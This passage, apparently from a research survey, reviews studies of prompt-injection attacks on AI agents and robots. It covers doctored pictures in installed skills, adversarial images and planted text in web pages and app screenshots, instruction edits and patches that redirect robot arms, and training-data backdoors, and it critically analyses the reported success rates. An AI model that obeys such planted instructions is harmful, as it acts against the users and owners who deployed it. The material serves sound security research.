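The higher success rate for pictures seems to contradict Zhang, Baroian and colleagues' finding that models mostly follow a typed instruction when it conflicts with one in an image. A further experiment with Kimi K3 helps to explain the difference. The researchers restored either the original text or the original pictures and measured success again. The table adds the rates for the instruction written out in text:

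| What the skill contained | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Doctored picture, with text directing the agent to it | 38.0% | 17.6% |
| Doctored picture, with the original text | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| Clean picture, with the malicious instruction written out in text | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| Clean picture, with the text that directs the agent to it | 0% | 0% |

Without the supporting text, the doctored picture was less effective than the plain written instruction. Kimi K3 usually treated the planted words as part of the illustration. They became effective when the skill's text presented the picture as part of the procedure. The overall gap of 16.4 percentage points between pictures and text is therefore evidence about disguised pictures in a package the agent already trusts, and much weaker evidence about pictures in general.

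The comparison also favours the pictures because people designed each one to blend the instruction into the teaching material, while the text version stated the malicious content outright. A text attack disguised with equal care might have done better than 26.7%.

It is also less clear than with a web page that the agent should have ignored the instruction, because the user installed the skill and presumably wanted the agent to follow it. Skills are meant to supply steps the user hasn't mentioned, so an agent that refused all such steps would be useless with them. The agent needs to notice when a step goes beyond the task. Matching invoices may require opening a ledger the user didn't name, but not sending it to a stranger.

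Scanners that check skills before installation didn't help. The researchers ran five public ones with their default settings. Based on the percentages of flagged packages, each scanner flagged between one and four of the 36 doctored skills and the same number of the 28 clean ones. Most of the alerts concerned material that was already in the clean versions. These scanners mainly read text and code, so they were unlikely to find an instruction in a picture.

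### From opening the picture to acting on it

For seven of the pairings, *MMSKILLRISK* traces how far each attack got. The agents opened the picture in 99.9% of cases, recognised the planted instruction in 84.3% and acted on it in 42.1%. Every attempt counted as a success, because submitting the operation was enough. The last column below is calculated from the other two:

| Agent software and model | Recognised the instruction | Acted on it | Acted, as a share of cases recognised |
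|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Kimi K2.6 | 70.4% | 65.7% | 93% |
| Claude Code, Kimi K2.6 | 53.7% | 50.9% | 95% |
| Codex, Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 38.0% | 39% |
| Claude Code, Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 17.6% | 18% |
| Codex, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 94.4% | 32.4% | 34% |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 100% | 27.8% | 28% |
| DeepSeek Harness, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.9% | 62.0% | 82% |

Kimi K2.6 was protected mostly by its failure to detect the instruction, which it missed in almost half of the cases in Claude Code. When it did detect the instruction, it nearly always followed it, so a version that read pictures better but was otherwise the same would be much easier to attack. Kimi K3, the successor to K2.6, detected the instruction nearly every time and usually declined to follow it. K3's protection is likely to last longer, since developers are working to make models read pictures better. The researchers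 had to infer detection from the record of each run, so a model that detected an instruction and silently ignored it may count as having missed it.

The agent software made a clear difference even with the same model. All three models that ran in both programs followed instructions in pictures more often in Codex than in Claude Code, by 14.8 percentage points for Kimi K2.6, 20.4 for Kimi K3 and 4.6 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The table suggests that the software can affect whether a model recognises the instruction or whether it acts on it. Kimi K2.6 recognised the instruction more often in Codex, but once it had done so, it was about equally likely to act on it in both programs. Kimi K3 nearly always recognised the instruction in both, but was about twice as likely to act on it in Codex.

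This doesn't mean that Codex is less safe in general, because when the instruction was in the text, the same three models obeyed it in 20% of cases in Codex and 23% in Claude Code. The way each program presents pictures may be responsible. Codex passes them to the model as attachments, while Claude Code includes them in the stream of input. But the two programs also differ in many other ways, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's safety figure from one program holds in another.

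### Naming an action and finding the button

In 2026, two research teams used the name *MIRAGE* for attacks on agents that work from screenshots, one for web pages and the other for phones. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), who studied web pages, argue that earlier screenshot attacks often needed control over much of the page or left visible noise. (They are not the Dai and Ma whose 2025 survey distinguishes camouflage from jailbreaks.) Their attacker is an advertiser or merchant who controls one picture on an honest website. The picture is about 300 pixels square, roughly a tenth of a 720p screenshot.

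The attacker replaces the picture with a computed one that still looks like an ordinary advertisement. In one example, a user wants to add *The Wire* to a watchlist, but the attacker wants the agent to click the "See All Where To Watch" button in the advertisement. The test has 163 such tasks across 137 websites.

Most of the tests used SeeAct, an agent that chooses an action in two stages. It first describes the next step in words, such as "click the purchase button", then uses the page's code to match that description to an element on the page. Dai and colleagues measured success at both stages. An attack succeeds at the first stage if the description is close enough in meaning to the attacker's intended action, or if it names both the action and the button. To succeed at the second stage as well, the attack must make the agent choose exactly the intended action and button.

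The table compares their attack with two others, WebInject and a pop-up attack. WebInject adds a perturbation to the whole page. The team rebuilt it because its code wasn't available. The pop-up attack shows the agent an obvious distraction.

| Model in SeeAct | MIRAGE: named / selected | WebInject: named / selected | Pop-up: named / selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.7% / 90.4% | 79.1% / 75.4% | 29.4% / 6.7% |
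| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% / 70.2% | 34.4% / 18.4% | 23.3% / 8.1% |
| Phi-4 | 98.3% / 97.2% | 81.6% / 17.2% | 15.3% / 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.1% / 95.6% | 59.5% / 41.7% | 16.6% / 9.8% |

WebInject's results with Phi-4 show how misleading the naming test can be. The model named the attacker's action in 81.6% of cases but selected the intended button in only 17.2%. If the description is slightly off, the agent may select another element or none, and the attack fails. Scoring only the text would make WebInject look slightly more effective against Phi-4 than against LLaVA-1.6, but it was less than a quarter as effective at producing the click. Some agents choose an action in a single stage, which removes this obstacle. The new attack succeeded 98.5% of the time on one of these, a browser tool in the OpenClaw agent.

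These very high rates depend on assumptions that favor the attacker. The attacker has full knowledge of the model, and all four models are small, open and old. Computing each picture took about an hour and used the page's screenshot and the model's prompt. The team also chose each target action to suit the user's request, which a real advertiser would seldom know in advance. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the need for full knowledge limits the attack against closed models.

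The researchers also tested whether people would notice the attack. Thirty participants saw pairs of screenshots, one with the new attack and one with an older attack, and chose the one that looked malicious. They chose the new attack in 22 of 300 comparisons. This shows that the new attack is less conspicuous than the older ones, most of which put visible text or noise on the page. The test didn't measure how often people would find the picture suspicious without an older attack beside it.

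### Comments and reviews on a phone

*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, who can only post ordinary content in an app, such as a product review or a comment, and needs no knowledge of the model. An image editor drew the planted text into screenshots in the app's own style. The team made 1,111 test cases, covering eleven attacker goals, from 96 real screenshots of ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok.

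Each model received one screenshot and a harmless task and chose one action. The attack succeeded if this was the attacker's action. Success rates were fairly similar for all five models:

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% |
| GLM-4.5V | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.0% |

Attack success depended much more on the attacker's goal than on the model. Text that looked like helpful guidance worked best, such as a request to wait, which GPT-4o mini obeyed in 88% of cases. Attempts to redirect the agent within the same screen, such as getting it to follow another user or grant a permission, mostly succeeded 17% to 26% of the time. Attempts to make it go back, press and hold, or type something succeeded least often. The average success rate combines actions with very different consequences, from a needless delay to a granted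 permission that could expose the user's contacts.

It is also hard to say how many of the taps within the screen the attack caused, because Guo and colleagues have no matching results for clean screenshots, as they acknowledge. They wrote the user's tasks so that at least three places on the screen were reasonable to tap, including every place where they might plant text. This was meant to ensure that a failure would reflect the planted text and not poor visual perception. But an agent that ignored the text and picked one of three reasonable places at random would tap the attacker's a third of the time, which is more than the 17% to 26% reported for redirection within the screen.

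This objection doesn't apply to waiting or swiping, because an agent is unlikely to do either on its own when the task calls for a tap. The 88% result for waiting is therefore stronger evidence that the agent obeys the attacker than the tapping results are, even though waiting does less harm.

Filtering out suspicious screenshots did not work well. A small model, prompted to check whether each screenshot looked authentic, flagged 58.7% of the doctored ones but also 36.5% of the clean ones. How realistic a doctored screenshot looked also had almost no relation to whether the attack succeeded, so a filter that removed the least realistic ones would leave the rest about as effective as before.

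Success rates in the two MIRAGE studies differ so much mainly because the attackers had different abilities. The web attacker computes an image for a known model, while the phone attacker writes a sentence that anyone with an account could post. The phone results are probably more relevant to most users, despite the lower success rates, because many more people could carry out that attack.

Both studies stop after one action on a fixed screenshot, so they don't measure what happens next. After a wrong tap, an agent might see an unfamiliar page and go back, or it might reach a page with more instructions that the attacker controls entirely. A wrong click on "Buy now" may lead only to a confirmation page. The rate of real harm could therefore be higher or lower than the single-action rate. Both studies also use screenshots in which the agent has already reached the attacker's content. An advertiser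 can pay for that exposure, but someone who posts a comment can't be sure an agent will reach it.

### What developers report

Developers publish their own figures for attacks on agents in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These figures can't be compared without knowing how many attempts the attacker had and which safeguards were active. The table gives figures for two older Anthropic models, from Anthropic's account of its browser extension and from VentureBeat's report on the Claude Opus 4.6 system card:

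| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Safeguards besides the model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | None | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | Original set | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | Improved set | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | None | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | None | 78.6% |
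| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | Active | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | None | 0% |

In the Opus 4.6 rates at 200 attempts, the attacker counts as successful if at least one of those attempts worked. The browser test of Opus 4.5 used an adaptive attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work. The table does not show that Opus 4.6 was worse than its predecessor, because the settings and attacks were different.

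The two graphical-interface rates without safeguards also show that attempts weren't independent. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 90% chance of succeeding within 12 attempts and would almost certainly succeed within 200. The actual success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, and all 200 attempts failed in about a fifth of them. The 200-attempt rate is relevant even to attacks through a web page if the attacker can keep changing the page while agents return to it.

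The system card's 0% for coding applies only to the kinds of content that the developer tested. In *MMSKILLRISK*, Opus 4.6 carried out 12.0% of the picture attacks while running in Claude Code, a coding agent. It also carried out 8.3% of the plain-text attacks, so the pictures can't fully explain the difference from the system card's result. The agent probably had more reason to trust the skill because the user had installed it.

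More recent Anthropic models do much better. The Decoder, citing the Claude Opus 5 system card, reports that browser attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample of attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, but real attackers don't choose at random, since they keep whatever works. In a more general prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic has since replaced both models, which it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

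According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, the route that matters most for agents. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tenten reports that unintended behaviour in OpenAI's internal test of computer use fell from 22.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra. With an additional safeguard called Auto-Review, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%. These are not attack success rates, because an agent can behave in unintended ways without any attacker, for example by deleting more files than the user wanted. Auto-Review removed about four fifths of the unintended behaviour with Sol but only a quarter with Astra, which shows that an external check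 can matter much more for a weaker model than for a stronger one.

The closest outside figure for Google comes from Zhang, Baroian and colleagues' strict test with typed text, in which attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 83.1% of the time. The model used ordinary tools in that test, so the figure doesn't show how often attacks would succeed when it has to find and click buttons on a screen.

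## Wrong actions by robots

Attacks on robots range from making a robot fail its task, which almost any disturbance can do, to making an arm complete a different task. Many robots record their actions only as a stream of numbers, whereas a software agent that clicks the wrong button leaves a tool call that someone can read afterwards.

### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model receives one or more camera images, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and often the current position of the robot's joints. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an action for an arm as seven numbers: three changes in position, three changes in rotation, and a gripper value between 0 (open) and 1 (closed). OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, divides the range of each number into 256 steps and predicts the numbers one after another, as a language model predicts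 words. Other models calculate the numbers directly.

Many models output several actions at once, called a chunk. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) describes a small model that turns two camera images, an instruction and six joint positions into a chunk of new joint positions, which the arm carries out in order. The model then produces the next chunk from new camera images and the same instruction. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) stress in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* that each action therefore changes the model's next input. If a patch makes the arm reach too far to the left, the next image shows the arm in the wrong place, with the patch still in the scene.

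A robot model may output seven numbers that move a gripper forward two centimetres. These are neither true nor false, so they can't be checked against the picture as a chatbot's description can. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo et al., 2026) points out that a model trained end to end may not expose its view of the scene, its reasoning or its plan. Researchers therefore judge an attack by what the robot does, often with a simulator that checks where the objects end up. Some newer models do output something before they act, such as a subtask or a box around the object to grasp.

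### Six goals, from failure to a chosen sequence

Attackers' goals for robots form a rough order of difficulty, depending on how much of the robot's behaviour the attacker has to determine:

| Goal | Test of success | Example, if the user wants the bowl on the plate |
|---|---|---|
| The task fails | The user's task is incomplete at the end of the run | The arm drops the bowl |
| The robot freezes | The arm stays still throughout | The arm never reaches for the bowl |
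| Needless extra steps | The run takes longer than without the attack | The arm hesitates and tries again |
| A broken physical constraint | More collisions, excessive force or joints past their limits | The arm presses the bowl into the table |
| One chosen movement | Many of the actions match the attacker's | The arm keeps moving forward |
| A chosen long sequence | The arm completes the attacker's sequence or task | The arm puts the bowl on the stove |

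A frozen robot has also failed its task, so in any set of runs the failure rate is at least as high as the freezing rate. But one attack's freezing rate can be higher than a different attack's failure rate. In *AttackVLA*'s tests on the model π0-FAST, an attack designed to freeze the arm succeeded in 59.8% of runs, while a patch attack called TMA made the task fail in 24.8%.

Making a robot repeat one movement is still a long way from making it carry out a task. To put a bowl on a stove, the arm has to reach, grasp, lift, carry, align and release, and each stage starts from wherever the last one ended. Puthumanaillam and colleagues derive a limit on how far an attacked run can end up from one that achieves the attacker's task. After K steps,

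distance ≤ L × (α^(K−1) × ε₀ + α^(K−2) × ε₁ + … + ε₍K−1₎)

Here εₖ is the difference at step k between the robot's action and the action that would serve the attacker from the same position. L measures how strongly actions affect the scene, and α measures how much a difference can grow from one step to the next. If α is 1.1 and the run has 20 steps, an error in the first step counts about six times as much as the same error in the last. Growing errors help an attacker who only wants the task to fail, but an attacker who wants the bowl on the stove has to keep them small from the start.

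### Failures, delays and violations measured separately

In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured three of these goals separately. For each goal, they trained a version of a small language model to edit the user's instruction, and they left the camera images unchanged. The language model learned first from example edits made with GPT-5 mini and then from the results of its own attacks, without access to the robot models' internals. They tested the attacks against six robot models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm.

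Wu and colleagues summarise the results as a 20.6% reduction in task success, a 55% increase in the length of action sequences and a 33% increase in constraint violations. These figures mix two kinds of change:

| Average over six models | No attack | Attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 93.9% | 73.3% | Down 20.6 percentage points |
| Steps per run | 183.7 | 282.3 | Up 55%, relative |
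| Constraint violations per run | 617.8 | 822.6 | Up 33%, relative |

The attack reduced task success by 22% in relative terms and more than quadrupled failures, from 6.1% to 26.7% of runs.

The count of violations combines collisions, excessive force, joints moving past their limits and abnormally large movements. A run without an attack already had more than three violations per step, so the count must include many minor events. A one-third rise in violations therefore doesn't mean that collisions rose by a third.

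The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of task. In LIBERO's Goal suite, where the robot could do several different things in the same scene, the attack cut task success from 100% to 51.1%, and violations rose to 2.6 times their usual number. In the Spatial and Object suites, task success fell by only 8.9 points and violations hardly changed. Changed words probably matter more in the Goal suite because the model can identify the task only from the instruction. Each model had 15 runs per suite, so the figures for single models are noisy.

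The edits for task failure changed 13 characters on average, but those for extra steps changed 122, which can be more text than the original instruction. Some edits can add a request to verify the task or break it down. A robot that takes longer because of added checks is arguably following its instruction, so the 55% result for extra steps is weaker evidence of a fault in the model than the 20.6-point result for task failure.

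### How much of a failure rate belongs to the attack

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents DURA, a method that uses an image generator to make a patch that looks like an ordinary picture and places it in the camera's view. The patch is meant to push the robot towards one chosen action, such as staying still, but the headline rate counts any failed run as a success for the attack. Unlike the main result of Wu and colleagues, this rate does not subtract the failures that occur without an attack.

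When the attacker had full access to OpenVLA's internals, the patch made every run fail. When the attacker could see only the model's actions, a patch built on a model trained in simulation made 86.0% of runs fail, and one built on a model trained on real-world recordings made 79.3% fail. Han and colleagues label the second figure "physical", but both figures come from simulated runs on LIBERO.

The baseline is large here. OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of runs with no patch and in 39.5% with a harmless one. Subtracting these rates gives:

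| Attacker's access | Failed runs | Excess over no patch | Excess over a harmless patch | Share of otherwise successful runs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 76.5 points | 60.5 points | 100% |
| Actions only, patch from simulation-trained model | 86.0% | 62.5 points | 46.5 points | 77% |
| Actions only, patch from model trained on real recordings | 79.3% | 55.8 points | 39.8 points | 66% |

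The last column uses the harmless patch as its baseline, on the assumption that runs that fail with it would also fail with the computed patch.

The computed pattern therefore accounts for 46.5 of the 86.0 points (54% of the headline rate) and for half of the 79.3%. The harmless patch is the right comparison here because it separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the scene. A robot's owner may care more about the comparison with no patch, since an attacker who puts any object in view also gains the 16 points that a harmless one causes.

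On LIBERO's longest tasks, the two DURA patches made without full access to the model led to failure in 80% and 74% of runs, only slightly more than the 67% for a harmless patch. The main rival method that used only the model's actions averaged failure rates of 42.3% and 39.3% over all tasks, about the same as a harmless patch. The evidence for DURA is much stronger against π0-FAST, where all runs failed even when the attacker could see only the actions, compared with 20.8% for a harmless patch.

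Han and colleagues also measured how often the robot performed the attacker's chosen action. It did so in 82.0% of steps when the attacker had full access and 67.3% without it, compared with 25.0% when there was no patch. This rate is better evidence of control than the failure rate, though a harmless patch might also have raised it above 25.0%.

Failures that happen without an attack could change how other studies are read too. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates above 60% for attacks on OpenVLA through text, images and both together. One of its methods, which makes words such as "left-most" in the instruction less precise, caused 50% of LIBERO's long tasks to fail. Han and colleagues' copy of OpenVLA failed 46.3% of those tasks with no attack. The two copies may differ, but a 50% failure rate on these tasks is little evidence that the attack worked.

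### Reaching a chosen task

In November 2025, *AttackVLA* compared eight existing attacks on three models and found that the attacks made tasks fail or left the arm motionless. None made a robot follow a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. The team achieved this with a backdoor planted during training, which it preferred because training can teach a model movements it couldn't otherwise perform. In 4% of the training demonstrations, the team added a trigger object to the images and a trigger word to the instruction, and replaced the recorded movements with the attacker's sequence.

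When both triggers were present, the arm carried out the sequence in 75.4% of simulated runs with OpenVLA, 51.6% with SpatialVLA and 48.2% with π0-FAST, an average of 58.4%. On the suite with the longest and most varied tasks, the average was 28.1%. These figures count only runs in which the arm reproduced the predefined sequence exactly. Adding a protective sentence before each instruction reduced the attack's success to zero, but the robot then failed all its normal tasks as well. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor that controls a whole trajectory with only 1% of the data poisoned.

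Three studies from 2026 redirected whole tasks without tampering with the training data. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacked models that write out their reasoning before they act. Its patch, which can be a tablecloth, steers both the reasoning and the movements. The robot arm completed the attacker's task in 52.5% of simulated runs, compared with 5.5% for a patch aimed only at the movements. The reasoning is an effective target because some models follow it closely. When the researchers gave the model GraspVLA an instruction for one task and reasoning for another, it did the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never did the one in the instruction.

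*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attack can redirect a robot to the attacker's task without written reasoning. Earlier methods computed a patch from recordings of the attacker's task, but an attacked arm soon reaches positions that the recordings don't contain. Ye and colleagues instead ran the robot under attack, used the same model to compute what the arm would do from each position it reached if given the attacker's instruction, and adjusted the image so that the attacked robot's actions would match. On object layouts not used to build the attack, the arm completed the attacker's task in 75.9% of runs when the attack slightly altered the whole image, and in 50.6% when it used a patch covering about 3.5% of the image. An older method achieved 43.2% and 46.2%, respectively.

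Puthumanaillam and colleagues obtained the same kind of result with small changes to the instruction, such as a misspelled word. The altered instruction could not mention the attacker's task, and a run counted as a success only if the attacker's outcome occurred and the user's did not. The success rate exceeded 90% on seven of the nine model designs tested.

Attackers can therefore now choose the task without a backdoor. However, the newer tests are less strict than *AttackVLA*'s because any route to the attacker's result counts as a success. They also redirect the robot to tasks it can already do, and Ye and colleagues' method depends on this. A backdoor may still be needed for a movement the model has never learned, or for one exact, long sequence of movements. Most of the tasks were also short, and Huang and colleagues tested only picking up and placing objects.

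The baseline hardly matters for this goal, because robots almost never carry out the attacker's task by accident. Random-noise patches caused them to do so in 1.6% of Huang and colleagues' runs and in almost none of Ye and colleagues' LIBERO runs. An attack that makes a robot carry out a chosen task 50% of the time is therefore much stronger evidence of control than one that causes any kind of failure 86% of the time.

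The visual attacks are limited mainly by the access to the model that they need. Both teams assumed full knowledge of the model, and Ye and colleagues' patches worked at most 12% of the time on a variant of the target model. Rewording the user's instruction also cut the success rate of one of their patches from 72.8% to 19.6%, though it made little difference to attacks that altered the whole image.

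### A small textured sphere

In September 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a physical object in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*. They computed a pattern for the surface of a sphere with a radius of 3 centimetres, using only the robots' behaviour. The goal was simply to make tasks fail. They placed the sphere at random positions in 13 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, either on a clean table or in a harder setting with clutter and changing light. The success rates below are averages of the results for the individual tasks:

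| Model and setting | No sphere | With sphere | Fall | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, clean table | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 points | 54% |
| RDT, harder setting | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 points | 94% |
| Pi0, clean table | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 points | 52% |
| Pi0, harder setting | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 points | 95% |

The sphere lowered success rates by a similar number of percentage points in both settings, but in the harder one the rate fell almost to zero, so the sphere eliminated a far larger share of successes there. However, the near-zero rates partly reflect how badly the robots did without the sphere.

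Yang and colleagues compare the textured sphere with no sphere, but not with a plain one. A plain sphere might also block the view or distract the model, as the harmless patch did in Han and colleagues' tests. The results therefore show that the sphere disrupts robots, but not how much its pattern contributes.

Yang and colleagues then printed the sphere and tried five of the tasks on real arms. Success fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% for Pi0. They divided the real fall in percentage points by the simulated one and calculated that the attack kept about 82% of its simulated effect. But even without the sphere, the real robots succeeded less often than the simulated ones, so their success rates had less room to fall. As a share of success without the sphere, the fall on these five tasks was no smaller on the real arms. It was 54% in simulation and 59% on the real arms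 for RDT, and 51% and 53% for Pi0.

### What simulation says about real arms

Other attacks didn't carry over so evenly. The table compares results for the same model in simulation and on a real arm, although the tasks differ:

| Attack and goal | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| *AttackVLA*'s backdoor, chosen sequence | 48.2% | 50% |
| Earlier backdoor TabVLA, static arm | 94.0% | 20% |
| Huang and colleagues' patch, chosen task | 75.8% | 33% (5 of 15) |
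| Ye and colleagues' patch, chosen task | 50.8% | 53% (8 of 15) |

No fixed discount converts an attack's success rate in simulation into a real-world rate. Small samples also make the rates uncertain, since 8 successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 79%. Huang and colleagues' patch disturbed at least one step of the robot's reasoning in 13 of 15 trials (87%) but led to the attacker's task, picking up a knife instead of a carrot, in only 5 (33%). Measuring only the disturbed reasoning would therefore have overstated how often the robot carried out the attacker's task.

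Some real-world results also need the baseline correction. With *AttackVLA*'s printed TMA patch, 42.5% of runs on a real arm failed. The team's backdoored model failed about 40% of its normal tasks on the same kind of arm with no trigger present. If the model in the patch test was no more reliable than that, the patch had almost no effect. Han and colleagues give no rate for their real arm, but it stopped when they put the patch in view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. An ordinary failure would be unlikely to follow that pattern.

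The real-world tests still favour the attacker in some respects. Huang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both adjusted their patches for the camera's angle and for colour changes from the printer and camera, which requires knowledge of the particular set-up. A more limited attacker can apparently still cause failures. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) found that one fixed patch, computed only from the early part of a run, markedly reduced task success over the whole run, including on real robots.

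Simulation also leaves out the lasting harm a mistake can cause. A simulator can be reset after a collision, but *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists irreversible physical consequences among the problems specific to robots. It also lists strict time limits on defences, which have to act before the robot does. Huang and colleagues built a defence for models that write out their reasoning, which checks whether the reasoning still matches the user's instruction. For GraspVLA, it took about 0.2 seconds per check and rejected 92.5% of attacks, but also 13% of normal cases. This kind of check can't be used on a robot that produces only movements, because there is no written reasoning to examine.

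## How single-output and multi-step attacks differ

In a single-output attack, one model response, such as a wrong label, decides whether the attacker has succeeded. A multi-step attack succeeds only if several outputs or actions in a row are what the attacker wants. For example, a robot arm made to put a bowl on the stove has to move as the attacker intends from the first reach to the final release. The natural test of a multi-step attack is the final state of the world, such as whether a file was copied or a payment completed. Researchers call success by this test end-to-end success.

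A response of any length, even a page of harmful instructions, counts as a single output because a judge can score it as soon as the model stops writing. The same planted button can serve either kind of attack. The attack is single-output if one click downloads a malicious file, but multi-step if the click opens a fake sign-in page, because the agent still has to type something into it.

### Multiplying the stages

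If an attack has n stages, S₁ to Sₙ, the chance that all of them succeed is:

P(end-to-end success) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ given S₁) × P(S₃ given S₁ and S₂) × … × P(Sₙ given all earlier stages)

For the lamp seller's attack to succeed, the agent has to open her listing, be misled by the photograph, choose her lamp, put it in the basket and pay. If each stage succeeds in 80% of the attempts that reach it, the whole attack succeeds in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of attempts. For the whole attack to succeed 80% of the time, each stage would need a success rate of about 96%.

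Each factor is the success rate among attempts that passed all the earlier stages, so rates measured separately on all attempts can't replace it. Suppose each of the five stages works in 80% of all attempts. The attack succeeds 80% of the time if the same 20% of attempts fail at every stage, but never if a different 20% fail at each stage.

The two-part tests of retrieval attacks and the stages traced in *MMSKILLRISK* are short chains of this kind, but longer ones exist. Brodt and colleagues divide prompt-injection attacks into seven stages and find at least 21 documented attacks that passed through four or more (cited in Paul and Nandy, 2026, *Beyond Single-Model Injection*).

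### From target text to a changed computer

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) followed one attack from the model's output to its effect on a computer. They placed a picture on a web page that an agent visited during a harmless task. The picture was computed to make the agent open a terminal, a window for typed commands, and enter the attacker's command. They combined 15 attacker objectives, such as copying a private key or deleting a folder of course notes, with two kinds of web page and four harmless user tasks. Running each combination on five open models gave 600 cases.

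The researchers checked whether the model produced the target text, whether the agent's software accepted the output as the attacker's action, and whether the computer changed as intended. The last column is calculated from their counts:

| Model | Target text produced | Accepted as an action | Computer changed | Changed, as a share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 84% |
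| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% | 33% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% | 13% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 84.5% (507 of 600) | 47.0% (282) | 20.3% (122) | 43% |

The count falls by 93 at the text stage, by 225 between text and action, and by 160 between action and effect. Of the 507 cases that succeeded at the text stage, between 189 and 282 (37% to 56%) also led to an accepted action. The exact share is unknown because Liu and colleagues measured the text on stored screenshots but the actions and effects in live runs, where the browser may crop or compress the picture. A case could fail on the stored screenshots and still work live, so some of the 282 accepted actions may come from cases that failed the text test. This uncertainty doesn't apply to UI-TARS, because the text test succeeded in all 120 of its cases.

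UI-TARS looks like the most vulnerable model when judged by the text it produced, but the least vulnerable when judged by what happened to the computer. The second result doesn't show that it resisted the attack, because its live runs tended to end in wrong clicks and repeated actions. A more competent version might do more of what the attacker wanted. Aguvis often wrote explanations or broken commands, and EvoCUA often kept inspecting the page without acting. The overall success rate of 20.3% also depends heavily on the choice of models, since Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 successes and the rate without it is 11.5%.

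The attacker had considerable advantages. Liu and colleagues computed a separate picture for each model using full knowledge of its internals, and all four user tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, which was one of the attacker's steps. The attack was also sensitive to the picture's position. In a separate test, the picture produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at its planned position and in none of 96 attempts at eight nearby positions.

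### Diverted, engaged, compromised

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, present AdaptiveVPI, a set of tests released in November. An agent working on a local copy of a real website meets a pop-up that looks like a routine notice. They record how far the attack gets:

- Diversion: the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- Engagement: it tries to interact with that page, for example by clicking or typing.
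- Compromise: it types into the fake sign-in form, grants the permission or requests the malicious file.

They tested two agents built on the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. One sees only screenshots, while the other also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. Each agent had 360 runs with a sign-in or permission page. Without any defence, the results were:

| Agent | Diverted | Engaged | Compromised |
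|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Screenshots and page elements | 100% | 84.7% | 83.9% |

The screenshot agent never stopped once it had reached the attacker's page. If the three stages had been independent and each had succeeded 93.3% of the time, the whole attack would have succeeded 81% of the time, so the stages were clearly not independent. An agent that treats the notice as genuine is unlikely to reject the page it leads to. The test for compromise is also fairly loose, because it counts any text the agent types into the sign-in form, even if it isn't the user's password.

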